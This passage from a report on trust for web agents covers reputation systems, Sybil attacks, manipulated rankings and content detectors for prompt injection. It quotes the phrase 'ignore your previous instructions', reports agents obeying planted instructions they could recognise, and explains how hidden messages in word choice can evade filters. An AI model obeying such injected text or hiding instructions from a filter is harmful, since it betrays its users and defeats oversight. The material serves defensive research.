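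Newcomers are at a disadvantage in real markets too. When people traded cards for the game Magic online, the trader without a reputation had to send their card first. *Informativeness and Incentive Compatibility for Reputation Systems* (Tang, 2008) summarises a field experiment by Resnick on eBay, in which an established seller earned 8.1% more on average under their own identity than under new ones. At that rate, a rice cooker that an established seller can sell for £80 would bring a new seller about £74.

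This also limits the effect of a bad score. Anyone whose score falls below a newcomer's has a reason to start again under a new identity, so the lowest scores tend to belong to people who haven't yet done so.

#### Fees and one name per person

An entry fee would also deter people from changing names, without anyone having to mistreat newcomers. But no single fee suits everyone. In Friedman and Resnick's example, players stay for 10 rounds on average, so full cooperation is worth 10 points to them. A poor player, who loses a full point for each unit of the fee, will join only if the fee is below 10. A rich player, who loses only a hundredth of a point per unit, can gain a point by cheating and then buy a new name, so deterring them takes a fee of more than 100. The price of registering a domain name works like an entry fee. A price that a hobbyist can afford will hardly deter a swindler who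 makes thousands from each domain.

Friedman and Resnick preferred a name that each person can get only once in a given setting, such as a group of support forums. An intermediary checks who the person is but doesn't learn which name they use. To explain the cryptography, they describe an applicant who puts a letter containing the new name in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, then signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't applied before and signs the unopened envelope, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The applicant can then show the signed letter to anyone without revealing who they are.

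People can still take part under ordinary names, but others will have good reason to distrust them. The scheme prevents people from creating fake supporters or starting over under a new name, but it requires the central authority that Douceur found necessary.

### Behaving well, then cheating

In the game with fixed names, players benefit from honesty only if they expect to play the next round. A player who knows that this round is their last gains a point by cheating and loses nothing. Friedman and Resnick rule this out by assuming that nobody knows in advance when they will leave, but they acknowledge that players who choose when to leave have a reason to cheat before leaving.

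Suppose a shop has a score of 99%, from 990 good orders out of 1,000, and makes £5 profit on each £80 rice cooker. One weekend it halves its prices, takes 400 prepaid orders at £40 and ships none of them. That brings in £16,000, as much as the profit on 3,200 honest sales. Its score stays at 99% all weekend because customers don't complain about parcels that aren't due yet. The score falls to 990/1,400, or about 71%, once all the complaints are in, but the owner no longer needs the shop's name by then.

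Putting more weight on recent behaviour only helps after the first complaints arrive. For an agent, limiting how much it can lose on one purchase is a more useful precaution. For example, a third party can hold the payment until the goods arrive, although Friedman and Resnick point out that such escrow services add significant costs. A sudden change, such as a halved price and a demand for payment in advance, is also a warning sign, but an agent has to read the offer to notice it.

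An owner can also sell a name that has a good reputation. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis in which the prospect of selling the name privately keeps its owner honest to the end, since cheating would destroy the reputation they hope to sell. But the buyer then starts with a reputation they did nothing to earn. In an earlier model by Tadelis, this trade in names makes a reputation less informative, though it still carries some information.

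### Taking over a reputation that someone else earned

Authentication ties a message or page to a name, so anyone who gains control of the name also gains its reputation. Free webmail accounts are the easiest to get, because the provider hands them out. Other servers can't block the provider's whole domain, so much of the defence falls to the provider. Google, for example, tests outgoing mail as well as incoming. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to stop, partly because the provider doesn't always learn whether the recipient treated a message as spam. Reports from cooperative recipients and other mail services supply some of this information.

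A spammer can also use one account at a reputable provider to reach millions of people by replaying signed mail. The spammer sends one message from the account to their own mailbox, and the provider's server signs it with DKIM. The spammer then sends exact copies from other machines. DKIM signs the text of a message and some of its headers, but not the delivery address, which is sent separately, so every copy passes DKIM and can pass DMARC as well. Limiting the number of messages per account doesn't help, because the provider handles only one outgoing message. The provider can put an expiry time in its signatures, and receiving servers can watch for large numbers of messages with the same signature.

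Attackers can also exploit a site's reputation by taking over its abandoned subdomains. A shop might point offers.shop.example at an outside hosting service, then cancel the service but forget to delete the DNS record. At some services, a stranger can then claim the abandoned address and publish under the shop's name, and can often get a valid security certificate for the subdomain too. Email has a similar weakness. If a shop's SPF record authorises a supplier's domain and the supplier lets that domain lapse, whoever registers it next can authorise their own servers to send mail for the shop. Owners can fix both problems by removing outdated DNS entries. Outsiders can limit the damage by scoring each subdomain separately, although an honest new subdomain then starts with no history.

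Finally, when an owner stops paying for a domain, someone else can register it. The new owner inherits any reputation records that other people attached to the name, and old links from other sites still lead there. A reputation system can protect itself by resetting a domain's score when its registration lapses or its owner changes, but it has to detect the change, and a private sale may leave little trace. A long history is good evidence about a source only if the same party controlled the source throughout.

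### Popularity as a stand-in for trust

When a source has no record of good behaviour, a reputation system can count its users instead, as SmartScreen does with its list of high-traffic sites. Stars on a code-sharing site and downloads in a marketplace for agents' add-ons are similar counts. They measure attention, and anyone who controls enough accounts or machines can inflate them.

Faking a payment costs more than faking a click, but often not much more. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied x402, a system through which software agents pay for online services in digital dollars. Their records cover 66 million payments between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent. Anyone can offer a service through x402, and a simple way to rank sellers is by the number of payments they have received. A seller can inflate that number by creating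 buyers and paying itself through them. Because the seller keeps the money, each fake payment costs only the transaction fee, which averaged 1.7 cents.

The researchers calculated the cost of promoting a fake seller to 813 real buyers, whose lists had 381 possible new sellers on average. Ranking first by this count for all of the buyers would take 12.8 million fake payments and cost $217,539, but ranking in the top 25 would cost only $310. The count was also a poor guide to what buyers wanted, since it ranked the seller a buyer chose next in first place for just 3.7% of buyers.

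Links between web pages are a subtler measure of popularity, because a link from a popular page can count for more than one from an obscure page. PageRank, the algorithm on which Google's founders built their search engine, scores each page by how often a surfer who follows links at random would be there. Tang gives an example with three pages that score 0.39, 0.21 and 0.40. The owner of the second page adds a fake page, links the two to each other and removes the second page's links to the other pages. The surfer now gets stuck between the second page and the fake one. The second page's score rises to 0.41 and the fake page gets 0.39, while the two honest pages drop to 0.11 and 0.08. As the owner adds more fake pages, the second page's score approaches 0.5.

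Operators often respond by hiding how their systems work. Tang describes Google as relying heavily on secrecy to stop site owners from tuning their pages to its algorithm. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting users' spam folders by how spam-like each message was, because spammers regularly send themselves test messages and would learn from the order. Christiano (2016), in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems*, compares this situation to cryptography before it had a theory. He observes that many reputation systems are vulnerable, and that only secrecy, low stakes or outside information about who is malicious protects them.

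### Scores that start from a trusted party

There is a mathematical reason why these counts are so easy to manipulate. In 2005, Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil attacks, though some asymmetric ones can. A reputation function scores each participant in a network using links that show who trusts or has dealt with whom. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of links, not on who the participants are. The theorem excludes functions that give everyone the same score, which can't be manipulated but are useless.

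Tang sketches the proof, which works by copying the network. Suppose there are four shops, and the attacker owns one that ranks below the best. The attacker creates three fake shops and links them just as the three real ones are linked, with the attacker's original shop as the only connection between the two halves. The best shop now has a fake twin in an identical position, so a symmetric function must give both the same score. The attacker gains whether or not the best shop still outranks the attacker's original shop. If it does, the attacker owns the twin that ties with it, and if it doesn't, the original shop has caught up.

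This shows that an attack always exists. Copying a network of a million sites would take many fakes, but the PageRank example needed only one. Counting how many pages repeat a claim is also a symmetric rule, so a fabricated consensus can fool an agent that uses it.

Tang defines symmetry slightly differently, as everyone seeing the same score for a given participant. One of Tang's own examples shows that this can't be quite the right condition. In a system by Sheldon and Hopcroft, the random surfer keeps going back to a set of trusted pages, and a page's score is the chance of reaching it before the next return. Fake pages can't raise that chance, since the surfer has to reach the attacker's page before following any link from it to a fake. Everyone therefore sees the same scores, yet nobody can raise their own by adding fakes. The theorem doesn't apply because the system treats some pages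 differently from the start. Tang worries about where the trusted pages come from and how anyone can be sure that none of them is malicious.

#### Flows and shortest paths

The trusted starting point can also be the user who is asking. The simplest such score depends on the number of steps from the user to a stranger, so someone a friend trusts ranks above someone whom that person trusts in turn. Attackers can't shorten the path from the user to themselves by adding fake accounts that the user can reach only through them.

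Another method, maximum flow, treats each link as a pipe with a capacity, such as the amount of money that has passed between two parties. A stranger's score is the most that could flow to them from the user through the whole network. If honest participants have given an attacker links with a total capacity of 5, neither the attacker nor any of the attacker's fake identities can score more than 5, because any flow to them must pass through those links.

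Tang disagrees with *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) about how far this protects people. Both accept that fakes can't raise the attacker's own score, but Stannat and colleagues add that the attacker can't overtake anyone either. In Tang's counterexample, the user trusts A and B directly and A also trusts B, so A scores 1 and B scores 2. If A withdraws its support for B, B drops to 1 and they tie. They probably disagree because Stannat and colleagues assume that something else ensures honest reports, whereas Tang lets participants lie. Ranking by shortest path resists even these lies, because a participant can lengthen only the paths that run through it, and those lead to people who already rank below it.

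Stannat and colleagues also point out a weakness unrelated to rank. The attacker with a capacity of 5 can put 1,000 fakes behind one account, and each can score 5. If an agent will risk a £5 deposit with any seller who scores 5, it can lose £5,000. The agent would need a single limit on its combined deposits with everyone it trusts through the same link.

#### An agent's own payment history

Ramji and colleagues built their system, Anduin, on maximum flow. It finds other buyers who have paid the same sellers as an agent, and suggests the new sellers that those buyers use. To promote a fake seller, an attacker has to pay the agent's existing sellers real money and can't get it back. The fake seller's score can't exceed the total of these payments, however many fake buyers the attacker creates.

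For example, an agent has paid one seller $4. A second buyer has paid $8 to that seller and $8 to a new one, and a third has paid $1 to each. Plain maximum flow gives the new seller a score of 4, because the flow can't exceed the $4 the agent has paid. This cap produces many ties. A second version scores each of the other buyers separately and adds the results, which gives 4 + 1 = 5. An amplified version multiplies the agent's $4 by the number of other buyers who connect the two sellers, which is two here, and gives 8.

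The researchers compared these with a standard recommendation rule that counts how many buyers two sellers have in common. The table shows the cost of promoting a fake seller to the same 813 buyers, who had spent a total of $41,331.

| Method | Put the buyer's next choice first | First place for all buyers | Top 25 for all buyers | First place for the biggest buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers in common | 23.2% | $358 | $50 | $1.86 |
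| Maximum flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 | $289 |
| Separate sums | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 | $289 |
| Amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 | $291 |

The amplified version is about as accurate as counting buyers in common and 23 times as expensive to manipulate. That is a strong result, but manipulation still costs only $291. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612 in 90 days, so a fraudulent seller could recover the cost with a fairly small share of that buyer's business. For an attacker who settles for a place in the top 25, the amplified version is only 11 times as expensive to manipulate.

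The guarantee also assumes that no seller the agent already pays is hostile, since a hostile one could return the attacker's money. It further assumes that no honest buyer has ever paid the attacker, because such a payment would reflect genuine service. It therefore doesn't cover a seller who behaves well for three months and then cheats, or one who cheats from the start and finds a few victims, because the ledger records payments but not whether buyers were happy. About half of the buyer–seller pairs in the data had only one payment between them, which could mean that the buyer was satisfied or that they were unhappy and never came back.

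Counting the days on which a buyer paid a seller, rather than the amount paid, deals with part of this problem. It gives more weight to returning customers, and it raised the amplified version's accuracy to 25.5%. Faking many days of payments costs little money but takes a long time, as with the year-old accounts.

An agent that can see its user's contacts and past orders has the starting point these methods need. If the user has bought from two kitchen shops for years, the agent can give weight to the brands and reviewers that those shops and their regular customers rely on. A thousand new accounts praising the leaky rice cooker then have no influence unless someone in that circle has dealt with them. In *Resisting Sybils in Peer-to-peer Markets*, Traupman calls this kind of full personalisation necessary for resisting fakes.

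Systems that place the most trust in sources close to the user are vulnerable when those sources are compromised. An attacker who hijacks a friend's account, or buys the lapsed domain of a shop the user trusts, gains that high level of trust. Attackers may also look for poorly connected users. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) reviews defences that spread trust outwards through a social network by short random walks. These defences rely on honest people having many links with one another and few with fake accounts. Schoenebeck and colleagues found that attacks at the edge of the network, where this is less true, can defeat them.

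Anduin's other limit is that it can't score every seller for every buyer. In tests, about one buyer in eleven next chose a seller that it couldn't reach from the buyer's history. A user with no history gets no scores, and a seller gets no score if none of the connected buyers has paid them. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved sellers, which means relying on whoever approved them.

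## What can content analysis catch, and what does it miss?

A page from a source with no history has no reputation score, so an agent can judge it only by its content. The usual tool against prompt injection is a detector, a program that reads each page before the agent does and estimates whether it contains a planted instruction. It does the job that the statistical filter did in Gmail.

### How a detector works

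A developer can train a classifier on labelled pages, some with an injection and some without, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge each page. The classifier is fast and costs little to run. It outputs only a score, and the developer can set the threshold. A general-purpose model needs no special training, but it is slower and often gives only a yes or no.

*WebAgentGuard* (2026) trains a judge model to read the user's instruction, a screenshot and the page's text, then write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. To make training examples, the developers gave another model the right answer for each page and asked it to write the reasoning as if it didn't know the answer. The user's instruction is useful evidence because "email your address to the office below" is a normal step for an agent claiming a warranty but a likely attack on one comparing rice cookers.

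Zhang and colleagues built a classifier called BrowseSafe for Perplexity, an AI search company with its own browser agent, and published it in November 2025 with a benchmark of 14,719 pages. They made the pages by anonymising text from real websites and wrapping it in realistic page code, then planted attacks in about half of them. Some attacks are in hidden code and others in visible paragraphs. Their wording ranges from "ignore your previous instructions" to bland office language about standard procedure.

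Harmless pages also contain hidden form fields, code comments and commands such as "click here". In early trials without such lookalikes, the models simply memorised words that were common in attacks. The team therefore added harmless lookalikes to both kinds of page. This made the task much harder. Across more than 20 detectors, average accuracy fell from about 90% on pages with no lookalikes to about 81% on pages with three. (Accuracy here is the average of two shares, the attacks caught and the harmless pages passed.)

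The team then trained an open model, Qwen3, on 11,039 of the pages and kept 3,680 for testing. In use, the agent's software marks every tool that can bring in outside text, such as one that opens web pages or reads email. The detector checks the raw text from these tools, because another model summarizing it might leave out the attack or be influenced by it. It splits long pages into chunks and scores them all at once while the agent plans its next step, so the check adds little delay.

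One suspicious chunk is enough to flag the whole page. This catches a single bad comment in a long thread but causes more false alarms. If each chunk has a 0.2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, a ten-chunk page has about a 2% chance. An attacker might also split an instruction between the top and bottom of a page so that each chunk looks harmless. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future research.

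They chose a threshold meant to give a 1% false alarm rate. They suggest that a system that recovers well from false alarms could accept a rate of 5% or 10% to catch more attacks, and propose sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model.

When BrowseSafe flags a page, the software replaces it with a notice that explains what happened. Without an explanation, the agent might assume the page had failed to load and try again. The notice leaves out the details of the attack because they might influence the agent, or help the attacker improve the attack if the agent repeated them. In Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, a flag instead blocks the agent's action or pauses it until the user approves.

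### How well detectors do

BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of the attacks in its test, with a false alarm rate of about 1.7%, and took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the general-purpose models in the test, caught about 80%, raised more false alarms, and usually took over 20 seconds. PromptGuard-2, a much smaller classifier that another group had trained on different data, caught only about 22%. Of the pages BrowseSafe flagged, 97.8% contained attacks, but that share would be far lower on the open web, where attacks are much rarer.

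The detectors found attacks in hidden data fields most easily, with an average accuracy of about 92%, compared with about 75% for attacks in rewritten visible paragraphs. They also did worse on attacks that weren't in English and on attacks that avoided obvious commands, which a detector will miss if it relies on what an attack looks like.

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a larger benchmark, *BrowseSafe++*, and a stronger pair of detectors, BrowseSafe-Guard. The benchmark contains 38,675 attacked pages, 32,187 of them with injections that a deployed browser agent had found on real websites over the previous year. Each attacked page is paired with a copy without the injection, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by learning which topics or layouts go with attacks.

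The training also uses the pairs. Let $a$ be the detector's score for the attacked page and $c$ its score for the clean twin, where a higher score means that an attack is more likely. Training adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\ln(1+e^{-a}) + \ln(1+e^{c})\right] + \lambda \ln\left(1+e^{\,m-a+c}\right)$$

The first part penalises a low score for the attacked page and a high score for its clean twin. The second part penalises the model unless the attacked page scores well above the twin. The text detector uses $\lambda = 0.75$ and $m = 0.5$. If it scores the attacked page at 2 and the twin at 1.5, the penalty is 1.43, because the detector has mostly reacted to something the two pages share. If it scores them at 3 and −3, the penalty is 0.05.

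The text detector has 0.8 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), compared with 30 billion for BrowseSafe. The table compares the text detector with GPT-6 Astra, which scored best among the general-purpose models on the benchmark's combined measure of misses and false alarms. The same page can reach a detector as HTML (the page's code), Markdown (lightly formatted text) or an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use). The shares of attacks caught are derived from the combined scores in the paper.

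| Detector | HTML: caught / false alarms | Markdown: caught / false alarms | Accessibility tree: caught / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% / 1.4% | 94% / 7.4% | 92% / 5.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97% / 0.8% | 84% / 0.9% | 83% / 1.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra as judge | 97% / 14.3% | 97% / 15.1% | 96% / 13.8% |

On Markdown, raising the threshold to avoid most false alarms increases the share of missed attacks from 6% to about 16%. GPT-6 Astra misses fewer attacks but flags about one in seven clean pages. BrowseSafe-Guard costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 or more for the frontier models, and takes 0.08 to 0.21 seconds per page.

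These figures probably overstate how well all the detectors work. The researchers found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of 25 text patterns, then had three language models each vote twice on whether a page contained an injection. A page needed four of the six votes to count as an injection. An attack was therefore left out if it fooled the classifier and matched none of the patterns, or if it fooled the language models.

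False alarms can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. An agent shopping for a rice cooker, for example, may be unable to open the best shop's page. In one experiment, an agent without a detector completed 97.85% of its tasks on clean pages. With BrowseSafe-Guard, which blocked 6.93% of the clean pages, it completed 91.21%.

Models often follow injections that they can recognise, which is a reason not to rely on the agent's own model to notice attacks. The researchers asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged it in the classification test. The researchers defined "following" broadly, to include adopting a tone or language that only the injection had asked for. Models differed widely, with GPT-6 Astra both flagging and following the injection on 1.6% of pages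 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.8%. A separate detector is useful because its verdict doesn't depend on how the agent behaves during a task.

### Where content analysis is strongest

Detectors are most useful where reputation gives little or no guidance, as with a new site. When Zhang and colleagues tested BrowseSafe on websites that it hadn't seen in training, its combined score for misses and false alarms rose slightly, from 0.905 to 0.935 out of 1. It scored lower on unfamiliar kinds of attack (0.863) and lower still on attacks in unfamiliar parts of the page (0.788). A detector can therefore judge a new site about as well as an old one, provided the attacker uses familiar methods.

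Content analysis can also catch hostile text on a reputable site. Almost a third of the 32,187 injections from real websites in *BrowseSafe++* came from shared documents and forums, where the site's owner usually didn't write the text. A detector can flag a single comment there without lowering the whole site's reputation score.

In both cases the detector is looking for an instruction, so it offers little protection against a lie such as the reviewer's invented recall.

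### Attackers change their wording

Spammers worked out twenty years ago how to get past content filters. A simple statistical filter gives each word a weight based on how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail, then adds up the weights. If "Viagra" is 200 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, its weight is ln 200, or 5.3. If "meeting" is ten times as common in legitimate mail, its weight is −2.3, so adding three words like it more than cancels out one "Viagra".

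In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many legitimate-looking words a spammer would need to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using them. Words that were common in news articles or online discussions but rare in spam worked much better. With the right list, adding 150 or fewer words to each message got half of the blocked spam through.

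Lowd and Meek found that a spammer who could send test messages to a filter could get half of the blocked spam past it by adding 30 words to each message. To find those words, the spammer could change a legitimate message one word at a time until the filter just blocked it, then test each candidate word by adding it to that message and seeing whether the message got through. Their early results suggested that frequent retraining was a good defence.

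BrowseSafe flags a page based on its worst chunk, which gives some protection against this trick because adding harmless paragraphs elsewhere on the page can't lower the score of the chunk that contains the attack. But the attacker can still add words inside that chunk or rewrite the instruction.

Attackers can also corrupt the examples that a filter learns from. In 2008, *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, demonstrated this on SpamBayes, a popular free filter. The researchers sent it messages filled with tens of thousands of ordinary words. The filter correctly learned that these messages were spam, but it also learned to associate their words with spam. When the messages made up 1% of the training mail, SpamBayes flagged so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep using the filter.

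It is easier to see why so few messages were enough by working through the score for a single word. SpamBayes starts from

$$P = \frac{s}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of the spam messages in training that contain the word, and $h$ is the share of the legitimate ones that do. Suppose there are 5,000 messages of each kind, and "colander" occurs in one spam message and ten legitimate ones. Its score is 1/11, or 0.09. After 101 attack messages containing the word, the score is 0.91. Most words in a language are rare, so the attack can turn a large part of the vocabulary into evidence of spam. The attack messages were very long, however. At 2% of the training mail, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original messages together.

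A narrower version of the attack can block a particular message. A contractor who wants to keep a rival's bid from reaching a client can send the client spam containing the rival's name, products and staff. In tests with 300 such messages, guessing 30% of the words in the target message was enough to change the filter's verdict 60% of the time. Nelson and colleagues greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack by measuring how each new message would affect the filter and leaving out any that did serious damage. A web detector that learns from newly flagged pages could face a similar attack, in which someone plants injections full of a competitor's product names.

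Attackers who keep adapting to an injection defence usually get past it, even when it stops nearly all fixed attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found this in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and Zhang and colleagues found it again in 2026.

Developers largely accept this. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI's 2026 article on the subject compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the company limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI wants similar limits on agents because filters will miss some attacks. The office email about restructuring worked in 50% of its tests.

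In November 2025, Anthropic reported that in its own tests against an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with no extra safeguards, and 1.4% with the company's newest ones. It said that even 1% was a "meaningful risk". The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that a later model, Opus 5, resisted every browser attack in 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but an agent that fails in 2% of scenarios would get the same result about 7% of the time, and attackers can try far more than 129 times.

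### A false statement can look just like a true one

The reviewer's sentence about a recall in March would read the same if the recall were real, so no detector that looks only at the sentence can judge it correctly in both cases. "This model is in stock" can become false overnight without anyone editing the page.

Some lies have a recognisable style that a classifier can learn. Scam pages, for example, often use capital letters, countdown timers and promises that are too good to be true. But a scammer can leave these out, and an honest shop may use them all. Schlichtkrull cites research in which human experts did no better than chance at spotting malicious intent from the text alone. Other cited research shows that language models can imitate the style of reliable writing, which makes style less useful to a classifier as the imitation improves.

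A model can reject some claims using what it already knows, such as a claim that rice boils at 20°C. It can also notice when a page contradicts itself or gets its sums wrong. Schlichtkrull mentions a proposal to discard documents when the model is very confident that they are false. Relying on the model's knowledge works best for old and well-known facts. But agents often search the web because they need something recent or obscure, such as a price or a recall, and then the model has little to compare the claim with.

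The agent then has to look for evidence elsewhere. Schlichtkrull proposes five steps adapted from automated fact-checking, a field that tries to reproduce the work of professional fact-checkers. The agent first decides which claims are worth checking, then looks for evidence, judges the sources of that evidence, reaches a verdict and explains it to the user.

For the rice cooker, the recall claim is worth checking because a recall would change the purchase, while a claim about the lid's colour probably isn't. The agent can search for a notice from the manufacturer or a product safety regulator. It can also look for an existing fact-check, since false claims often reappear. Researchers in automated fact-checking treat using earlier fact-checks as cheating, because none may exist when a claim first appears, but an agent has no reason to follow that rule.

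Suppose the agent finds three blogs that repeat the recall and no notice from the regulator. The blogs add little if they all copied the reviewer, and Schlichtkrull notes that misleading pages from different sources tend to cluster together. The missing notice is stronger evidence against the recall if the regulator publishes every recall promptly than if it is slow. So the agent needs to know who copied whom and how complete the regulator's records are. These are facts about the sources that the agent can't get from the text of the original claim.

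The agent could check the regulator's reliability too, but that would require yet another source. At some point it has to accept a source because of its record or because someone it trusts has approved it. Fact-checking can therefore reduce how much an agent relies on a single page's reputation, but it can't remove reputation from the decision. In Schlichtkrull's tests, a warning about the source protected the models better than a fact-check did. Checking also takes time and money, since each claim needs extra searches and computation, so the agent first has to choose which claims to check.

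### A mathematical limit on filters

Even if a page contains an instruction, a filter may be unable to find it in a reasonable time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for chatbots whose users want harmful answers. The argument also applies to hostile web pages, because they too enter a model as text.

Their main theorem is that, for any program that writes varied, harmless prompts, there is another program that writes harmful ones and a language model that obeys them, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. In the proof, the second program hides the harmful instruction in its choice of ordinary words, and recovering the instruction requires solving a puzzle that the filter doesn't have time to solve.

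To see roughly how the hiding works, suppose a program writes rice cooker reviews and flips a coin to choose between "good" and "nice". The attacker replaces the coin flips with an encrypted message, writing "good" for 1 and "nice" for 0. An encrypted message looks like random coin flips, so the reviews look just like any others. A model that has a description of the program can recover the 1s and 0s from the words. The attacker needs enough such choices to fit the whole message, which is why the theorem requires the harmless prompts to be varied.

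To read the message, the model needs a key, which it gets by solving a time-lock puzzle. In the puzzle that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number $r$ and squares it $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $n$ each time. The result is

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

With $r = 2$, $t = 10$ and $n = 77$, ten squarings give 16. The attacker knows that 77 is 7 × 11, which lets them reduce the exponent from 1,024 to 4 and get 2⁴ = 16 almost at once. With a large enough $n$, nobody else can find the factors in a reasonable time, so everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The attacker sets $t$ so that the model has time to finish and the filter doesn't.

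The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that is, puzzles with no shortcut for solvers who lack the attacker's secret. Cryptographers generally believe this but haven't proved it. The proof also assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and can't inspect the model's internal workings, although its developers may test the model's responses while training the filter. These assumptions about the filter are realistic for web agents. BrowseSafe-Guard, for example, is useful largely because it is much smaller and faster than the models it protects. The theorem wouldn't apply to a filter as powerful as the agent, but such a filter would cost about as much to run as the agent, and its developers would have to make sure that the filter itself was safe.

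The theorem shows only that such a model can exist. The model in the proof searches its input for hidden puzzles, solves them and follows the instructions it finds. Current agents don't do this as far as anyone knows, and an attacker can't add the ability by writing a forum post. If the post openly asked the agent to decode a secret message, a filter could flag the request. Someone who controlled a model's training might be able to build in the ability, and Ball and colleagues prove related results for models that cooperate with an attacker. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, even a filter much more powerful than the one in the main theorem can't find the hidden prompts.

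Ball and colleagues accept that their model may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. Their example is a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that seemed only theoretical until 2016, when a thief used it to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch everything, but it isn't evidence that BrowseSafe-Guard misses more attacks than its tests suggest. The paper's conclusion that external filters can't make AI safe is broader than its theorem, which doesn't show how well filters work on the models people use.

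A filter could rewrite every page instead of just passing or blocking it. Changing "nice" to "good" throughout the reviews would destroy the hidden message. But Ball and colleagues show that an attacker could get around this too if some way of marking text survived the filter's edits.

They also prove that filtering a model's output can be impossible when the harm is hard to recognise, but note that a filter is easy to build when the harm is easy to recognise. Some of the worst outcomes for a shopping agent are easy to recognise. A program can compare the address on an order with the user's own, or refuse any payment over £80, without working out whether the page that prompted the purchase contained an attack.

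## How far does the email approach carry over to agents on the open web?

Content filters miss some attacks and can't recognise most lies, so an agent needs other evidence about what it reads. Gmail got much of its evidence about email from sender reputation. An agent could keep similar records for websites, but the web differs from email in five ways that affect how useful those records would be.

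| | Email | An agent on the open web |
|---|---|---|
| What authentication proves | Which domain sent the message | Which domain served the page, but not who wrote each part of it |
| Whether victims report harm | Recipients can mark a message as spam | The user may never see the attack or notice its effect |
| How much history there is | A lot for established senders, none for new ones | A lot for a few thousand big sites, little for most others, and very little for individual commenters |
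| What one miss costs | Usually a few seconds of the reader's time | Anything from an odd summary to stolen card details |
| Who starts the contact | The sender | The agent, by searching or following a link |

### What a certificate proves

A website's security certificate does roughly what DKIM does for an email. Like DKIM, it can't stop a scammer from using a domain that looks like a well-known one.

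*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a lookalike site found by the security company Zscaler. Its domain imitated that of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and it contained hidden instructions for agents to treat it as the "authoritative" DeBank and rank it first. Zscaler tried the site on an agent running 26 different language models. Two, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged it legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site. A record of which domain belongs to which business is therefore as useful to an agent as to a mail server.

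The bigger difference is who wrote the text. An email normally has one sender who is responsible for all of it, even if it quotes other people or contains advertisements, whereas a web page may be full of text that the site's operator has never read.

### Many authors at one address

The page where the agent finds the leaky rice cooker contains material from several sources, but all of it arrives from one address under one certificate. The site's developers wrote the menus and the "buy" button, customers wrote the reviews, and an advertising network filled the banner. If the site is a marketplace, an outside seller wrote the product description.

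*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) sorts pages into the same four groups. It compares the danger of injection to cross-site scripting, an old attack in which someone posts program code on a harmless site and other visitors' browsers run it. Websites began stripping code out of comments before publishing them, but that doesn't help against an injection, which is written in ordinary language.

Villa and Tan measured how mixed real pages are by having a language model label the parts of 5,664 pages. Half came from a public web archive, one page from each of 2,832 very popular domains, and half came from recordings of tasks on interactive websites. The model identified 90,408 pieces of content from outsiders, about 9 per archived page and 23 per recorded page. Popular sites therefore carry plenty of strangers' text, and the kinds of page where agents work seem to carry even more.

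A single score for the whole domain hides a few bad contributors among many good ones. Suppose a job site has a million listings and 80 contain injections. Its score is 99.992%, and under Gmail's 2006 rule all the listings would get through without a further content check. If the agent blocked the site instead, it would lose 999,920 harmless listings.

Free webmail causes similar trouble for mail servers, but an email address identifies an account, and the provider's signature normally covers that address, so a server can keep a record for each account, as TxRep does. The username above a forum post is only more text on the page. The agent has to trust the site about who wrote the post, and a program has no standard way to tell where one person's text ends and the next person's begins.

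Browsers can already separate some parts of a page. An advertisement often sits in its own frame, which loads from the advertiser's domain. Reviews usually come from the shop's own server, so a browser can't use their origin to separate them from the shop's own content. In *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) instead count content as untrusted if the page's owner can't vouch for it, wherever it came from. By that test, listings that a shop copies from other sellers are untrusted, even though the shop posted them itself.

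Nikolić and colleagues marked all the untrusted regions on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand. For each site they needed only 15 to 30 selectors, short patterns that pick out parts of a page by their code. A site's owner could easily do this, but an agent's maker can't do it by hand for the whole web.

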